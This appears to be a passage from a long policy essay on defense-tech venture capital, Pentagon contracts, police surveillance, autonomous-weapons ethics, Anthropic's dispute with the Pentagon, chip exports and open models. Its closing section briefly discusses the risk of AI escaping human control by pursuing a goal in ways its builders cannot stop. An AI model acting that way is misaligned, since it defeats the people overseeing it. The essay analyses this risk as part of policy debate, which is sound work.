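Part of the delay came from the Army, which was developing its own intelligence software with traditional contractors. In 2016 Palantir sued over the Army's plan to commission a new version, citing a 1994 law that requires agencies to consider commercial products before paying for custom ones. A judge ruled that the Army had not properly considered commercial products, and an appeals court agreed in 2018. The next year the Army chose Palantir for a contract with a ceiling of more than $800 million.

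Boyle is right that the law already favored commercial technology and officials ignored it. But a lawsuit helped change the Army's behavior, which suggests that enforcing the law matters as well as changing the culture. Few startups, though, can sustain a two-year court case against their most important customer.

In 2025 the Army signed a ten-year agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion, replacing about 75 contracts. Anduril later signed a similar agreement. Palantir's revenue grew by more than half in 2025, to about $4.5 billion, and slightly more than half of that came from governments. In August 2026 the company was worth over $400 billion, more than Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics combined (FitzGerald 2026, *A Tale of Two Markets*). That is roughly 90 times its 2025 revenue. Commercial customers account for a good part of the growth, so Palantir's market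 value is a poor measure of what investors expect from the Pentagon.

### Flock Safety and the surveillance objection

Flock Safety sells to police departments rather than armies, and the main objection to it is about privacy. Boyle argued to Noahpinion that cities are short of police officers and that Flock's cheap solar-powered cameras can help them solve crimes involving cars. Flock has claimed that its technology helps solve about a tenth of reported crime in the United States, but the figure comes from the company's own research.

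Flock's cameras photograph every passing car, and very few of the drivers are suspected of a crime. Police can also search cameras well beyond their own town if other departments share access. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Local police elsewhere have also run searches on behalf of federal immigration agents.

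Ulevitch is partly right that local voters and officials can decide whether less crime is worth the cameras. Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, both ended their Flock programs in 2025 after public opposition, which is how local control should work. But the network weakens his argument, because residents of one town cannot vote out a sheriff in another state who searches their cameras, and someone driving through has no vote in either place. Towns can turn off sharing, and Flock has added tools to block searches that state law forbids. Ulevitch's argument would be much stronger if sharing across state lines were allowed only after a town's elected council had voted for it.

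### How much Pentagon money reaches startups?

Boyle wanted the Pentagon to choose winners and give them large contracts. The Reagan Institute's count of 15 leading defense-tech companies shows how far the Pentagon had moved toward this by September 2025, the end of the fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | 15 defense-tech companies | All Pentagon contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.8 billion | $472.2 billion | 0.4% |
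| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $456.9 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $4.3 billion | $506.2 billion | 0.8% |

The share doubled in 2024 and then barely changed, because total spending grew almost as fast as spending on these companies. SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril received 84 percent of the 2025 money, and the first two are more than 20 years old. The other twelve companies, which include Shield AI, Skydio and Hadrian, received about $700 million in total, an average of less than $60 million each.

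A wider count gives a similar result. The Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry association, ranks 100 privately funded national security companies each year. Federal agencies committed $4.3 billion to the companies on its latest list in fiscal 2025, up 22 percent, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). A blog quoted in Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) puts their share of Pentagon contracts at 0.5 percent. Dividing the $4.3 billion by the $521 billion of contracts counted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) would give 0.8 percent. The five largest prime contractors take about 30 percent.

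FitzGerald cites government auditors who found that only 14 percent of 450 prototype awards that the Defense Innovation Unit made between 2016 and 2023 had led to production. The figure was 51 percent for completed prototypes, so the low overall rate partly reflects unfinished work. But many startups run short of money before they complete their prototypes.

These numbers are an imperfect test of the thesis. They leave out classified contracts and sales to prime contractors, which are Hadrian's main business. A startup that replaces a $2 million missile with a $200,000 one also ends up with a smaller share of spending, even though it has done what its backers promised. The 2025 fiscal year ended before the Army, missile and submarine deals of 2026, so the next count should be higher.

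Most venture-backed weapons makers have received little money from the Pentagon, which is hard to reconcile with the more alarmed accounts of Silicon Valley's influence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) describes technology companies as having opened the Pentagon's checkbook "wide." That may be true of a few companies, and the large contract ceilings could make it true of more.

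### Boyle's two forecasts

In 2022 Boyle told Noahpinion she feared that private capital and the best software engineers would go elsewhere unless defense startups won real production contracts and programs of record within 18 months. By that deadline, around the end of 2023, startups had mostly not won them, as the 0.4 percent share for that year shows. The Silicon Valley Defense Group complained in an early report of "lip service and door prizes," according to Defense Daily's *Lots Of Capital, Not So Much Federal Contracts For National Security Startups*.

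Investors nevertheless stayed, and later put in far more money. FitzGerald puts venture investment in defense technology at about $49 billion in 2025. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) uses a much narrower definition and counts $9.6 billion for 2025 and $14.6 billion for the first five months of 2026. Anduril's May round made up about a third of that $14.6 billion, so the boom is less broad than the total suggests.

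Boyle was therefore wrong about how long investors would wait. The war in Ukraine and rising defense budgets gave them reasons for patience that she could not fully have foreseen. The military has benefited from that patience. The Hoover Institution's *Venture Capital and National Security* describes venture-backed startups as a privately financed reserve that can design and test new systems while investors pay much of the early cost. But investors will keep funding these startups only as long as they expect the Pentagon to buy their products. FitzGerald now warns, much as Boyle did, that without production contracts startups will run out of money and have to merge or sell. Far more money is at stake than in 2022, so more damage would follow if investors lost patience.

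Her other forecast has held up better. She said that if a16z did its job right, every venture firm would have an American Dynamism practice. Not every firm does, but defense investing now reaches well beyond a16z. The number of companies eligible for the Silicon Valley Defense Group's list rose from about 300 to 1,200 in four years, and a16z had backed only 15 of the 100 on the latest list. General Catalyst, which Boyle left in 2021, now has its own defense and industry practice. Investors have mainly taken up the defense part of her idea, and there is much less sign of a rush into housing or schools.

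The fall in technology shares in autumn 2026 is the first serious test of this enthusiasm. The Nasdaq dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, The Next Web reported, four days before Anduril's employee share sale was due to close at a price set in October. The effect on Anduril's value is not yet visible, because a private company gets a new price only when someone buys its shares. A long slump would probably delay its stock market listing, so a16z would have to wait longer to turn its paper gains into cash. Anduril raised $5 billion in May and can wait. Startups that depend on prototype awards have less time, since they may need new investors before the Pentagon decides whether to buy.

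## Why do its advocates treat AI as national power?

The Pentagon's budget is only part of why investors are interested in defense startups. Many of the people who fund and run these companies also believe that AI will largely determine which country is strongest, so they see most proposals to slow it down as helping China.

### The argument

The case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology decides a country's economic and military strength.
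2. AI is the decisive technology.
3. China is the rival.
4. Slowing American AI therefore helps China.

Horowitz states the premises most directly, in his January 2026 announcement of the new funds. If America fails to win in technology, he writes, "it will lose economically, militarily, geopolitically, and culturally." He calls AI and crypto the key architectures of the future and says competition with China is intense. He thinks policy mistakes have already begun to erode America's lead in both technologies.

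Karp makes the military case in *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with his Palantir colleague Nicholas Zamiska. He argues that hard power in this century will rest on software and that adversaries will build AI weapons whether or not Americans stop to debate them. The title of an a16z interview with him, listed on a16z's *Katherine Boyle*, calls the AI race "zero-sum." In a 2025 TED talk, Luckey described a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that the United States lacks the weapons to stop. He argued that America cannot match China's numbers with traditional ships and missiles and needs autonomous systems instead.

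The premises are plausible, although Horowitz's second one is odd. It is hard to see how crypto would help anyone defend Taiwan, and a16z is a large investor in it. The conclusion is the weakest part, because it depends on what a given rule does. The argument works well against a ban on new data centers, which could delay American companies by years, but poorly against a requirement to test a model before release, which might delay them by weeks and prevent an expensive failure.

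The AI race is not really zero-sum, since a drug that an American company discovers with AI can also treat patients in Shanghai. But the case for treating AI as national power doesn't depend on the race being zero-sum. Military strength is relative, so it is enough that China would be more dangerous to the United States and its allies if it advanced faster in AI.

### Does China lead in 57 of 64 critical technologies?

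At its March 2026 summit, a16z quantified the threat from China, writing that the United States once led in 60 of the 64 most critical technologies but now leads in only seven, while China leads in 57.

The firm gave no source. The figures match an edition of the Critical Technology Tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defense and security think tank. ASPI's *Our Reports* dates that edition to August 2024. Coughter's summary of it gives the same 60 for 2003 to 2007 and the same 57 for 2019 to 2023.

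The numbers were already out of date at the time of the summit, and newer ones would have strengthened a16z's case. ASPI had since expanded its list to 74 technologies and found China ahead in 66, according to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). In the latest edition, China leads in 69 of the 74, according to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), published on March 31.

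But ASPI says a country "leads" in a technology only in the sense that it published the most papers, over five years, among the 10 percent that other researchers cite most. ASPI says this measures research effort rather than a country's current technological level, and it treats the count as a forecast.

China overtook the United States in highly cited papers on language processing in the latest edition, yet the strongest language models are still American. The companies that build those models keep many of their methods secret, so counting papers leaves out much of what they know. The earlier edition found that the United States employs the largest share of the world's most-cited researchers.

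The count is an even poorer measure of weapons, because armies keep their best designs secret and papers don't show how many missiles a factory can produce. Iran ranks third in research on a propulsion system that lets submarines stay submerged for weeks, but few people would call its submarine fleet the third best in the world. But Iran also ranked fourth in drone and swarming research between 2011 and 2015, years before Russia began firing Iranian drones at Ukrainian cities, so ASPI's forecasts are worth taking seriously. China now publishes more than three times as much highly cited research on autonomous systems and advanced robotics as its nearest competitor, which should worry American planners even if it doesn't show which country has the better drones today.

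The figures support a fear that China will pull ahead, but not a16z's statement that America has "almost entirely lost that lead" in the technologies themselves. They are also a strange argument for venture capital, because ASPI's analysts credit China's rise to sustained public spending on research. The analysts criticize the current American administration, which a16z's founders helped elect, for cutting its research spending.

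### The moral case for AI weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. A country might gain power from such weapons and still be wrong to use them, so advocates of American Dynamism also need a moral argument.

Boyle and Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, published an op-ed on AI weapons in July 2026. According to their public summary, it argued that the principles of just war still apply to these weapons and that American restraint would let adversaries fight on their own terms. Just war doctrine allows a country to fight in legitimate defense after peaceful alternatives have failed. It also requires soldiers to spare civilians and to use no more force than the military aim justifies.

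Luckey compares AI weapons with the crude ones that armies already use. *Who Bears the Sword*, by pastormiles, quotes him as seeing "no moral high ground" in a land mine that can't tell a school bus from Russian armor. He is right that a weapon is not humane just because it contains no AI. But a missile's human operator can also avoid hitting a school bus, so the harder comparison is between an autonomous weapon and the same weapon with a person approving each strike.

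Charles Camosy, a Catholic ethicist, accepts just war doctrine and draws the opposite conclusion from it. In the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026), he argues that only a human being can judge whether a target is a civilian or whether the likely deaths are proportionate. He rejects the reply that machines will make fewer mistakes. His position is hard to hold if machines do make fewer mistakes, because insisting on a human would then lead to more civilian deaths. The best defense of it is that responsibility should stay with people, which is why National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026) argues that soldiers, rather than AI, should do the killing. Both pieces appeared in conservative publications, so Boyle and Stephens can't dismiss the objection as the old left-wing suspicion of the military.

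Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), calls just war theory "outdated," while keeping a right to self-defense in the strictest sense, and says it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems. *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) quotes both passages and disagrees with the first.

Schwarz, who earlier criticized venture capital's influence on the military, doubts that following the rules is enough. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) points out that not everything lawful is ethical. She argues that responsibility means answering to the people whom force affects and treating them as people rather than data points. She wants governments to ask whether their present course leads to a more violent future.

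The arms-race objection is that if America builds faster weapons to deter China, China will build them too to deter America, and leaders on both sides will have less time to think in a crisis. Leo warns that AI makes war quicker and more impersonal and lowers the threshold for violence.

Albert replies that democracies need AI for deterrence. Authoritarian states and armed groups are already racing to use it, so democracies that abstain would endanger the vulnerable people the pope wants to protect. Camosy admits that this argument has force and that America might lose ground, but he answers that some useful acts are still wrong and that diplomacy has restrained weapons before, including land mines. That precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty against land mines, and several of Russia's neighbors have recently left it.

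The deterrence reply is convincing for military AI in general but less so for autonomous weapons. Albert agrees with the pope that humans should make lethal decisions. The best argument against this view comes from Ukraine, where jamming cut the links between Anduril's drones and their operators. A drone that loses contact must either act on its own or fail, and if an army doesn't allow autonomous action, its enemy has a strong reason to jam.

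The Pentagon now requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but Albert notes that its rule never defines the phrase. Camosy supports a bipartisan bill that would require meaningful human control and, for five years, require AI-chosen targets to be checked against a source that doesn't use AI. He says Vice President JD Vance, the tech right's closest ally in the White House, supports such a law.

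### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Palantir built Anthropic's Claude models into its Maven Smart System, which helps the military identify targets, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. But Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

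In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive refused and gave a different reason for each of the company's limits on use.

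He objected to autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds, saying that today's AI is too unreliable to run them, though they might one day prove critical to national defense. He objected to surveillance on principle. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up with this capability.

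Amodei also wants America to use AI to defeat its autocratic adversaries, and the dispute was over who should set the limits. He says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude.

Ulevitch thinks elected governments should decide how the military uses AI. He told Semafor that he would not want officials calling him to ask whether they can "hit the enter button," and that he trusts a system in which voters choose leaders, leaders make laws and others oversee them. The image is unfair to Anthropic, because the company's limits covered broad kinds of use rather than individual strikes. Amodei (2026) agreed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military.

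Ulevitch's principle is stronger than his example. Nobody elected Amodei, and if every leading AI company wrote the same limits into its contracts, a handful of executives would in effect be making military policy. But trusting the law is little help where the law doesn't cover a practice, as Amodei says is the case with purchased data. Letting Anthropic decline the Pentagon's terms also did not give the company control of the army. The Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and it announced a deal with OpenAI within a day of Anthropic's refusal.

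President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. Hegseth also barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

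In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record behind the government's actions "slim." She found that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order still lets the Pentagon stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

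A month later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. It found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk in the department's own systems, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, but it had not decided by November 20. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors run, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's unrelated business with the same contractors.

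Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling lets the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Defense startups should worry about this more than Anthropic does, because many have no other customer of comparable size. Some people close to the tech right saw the danger. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the right, and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House.

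The camp's premise that AI decides wars is also an argument against the Pentagon, because expelling one of the country's best AI suppliers during a conflict would then hurt the war effort. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that an army can't rely on a supplier that reserves the right to refuse, but that is a reason to change suppliers rather than to punish one.

### Chips and open models

People who accept the national-power argument still disagree about what to sell or give away. Amodei wants strong export controls on AI chips so that democracies keep their advantage. David Sacks, the venture investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, favored selling China some American chips, partly to keep Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

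If AI determines national strength and chips limit how much AI a country can run, selling chips to a rival looks like a mistake. Sacks's policy makes sense only if China would soon have made comparable chips anyway, or if dependence on Nvidia would give Washington real leverage. Both are possible, but anyone selling the chips has an obvious interest in believing so.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, similarly divide the camp's aims. a16z's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026) summarizes Horowitz's view that they are a form of cultural influence. On this account, a model's weights encode values and will shape how billions of devices answer questions about free speech or Tiananmen Square. Horowitz accuses the Biden administration of favoring closed models while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek took the lead in open ones. But in July 2024 Biden's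 Commerce Department recommended against restricting open-weight models.

a16z's claim that DeepSeek runs inside "every major US company" is surely an exaggeration, but the trend is real. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among American companies that use Chinese open models. a16z is an investor in Cursor's maker. A startup that picks the cheapest good model is doing what its investors normally want, even if those investors also think America should win the contest over models. The chairs would bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and build up American ones.

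Users can retrain an open model, which weakens the influence argument. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions China censors. China's army, like everyone else, can also use an American open model. Horowitz's side answers that the secrets would leak anyway, and a16z's summary cites the many Chinese nationals at Google and OpenAI. Their nationality is not evidence that any of them leaked secrets. A better argument is that China already has good models of its own, so another American one adds little to its strength and may win users elsewhere.

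### What about losing control of AI?

Some researchers warn that advanced AI could escape human control. Neither Horowitz's January post nor the summit announcement addresses this risk. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World," Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. In his view, AI is code that people build, own and control, and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He thought the greater risk was that China would win the AI race.

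This addresses only the crudest form of the warning. A system that isn't alive can still do damage if it pursues the goal its developers gave it in a way they didn't intend and can't stop in time. Karp took the danger more seriously in a 2023 essay for The New York Times. He conceded that even the builders of AI models don't fully understand how they work, and he wanted safeguards on the models' connections to power grids and military networks. He still opposed a halt to military development.

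Karp's position is more defensible, but it leaves a problem with the race itself. If America lost control of a powerful system, having built it before China would not help, and both countries might gain by slowing down together. The camp's best reply is that China could promise to slow down and then continue in secret. The strength of that reply depends on whether each country could check what the other was doing in its data centers, which the national-power argument mostly leaves out.
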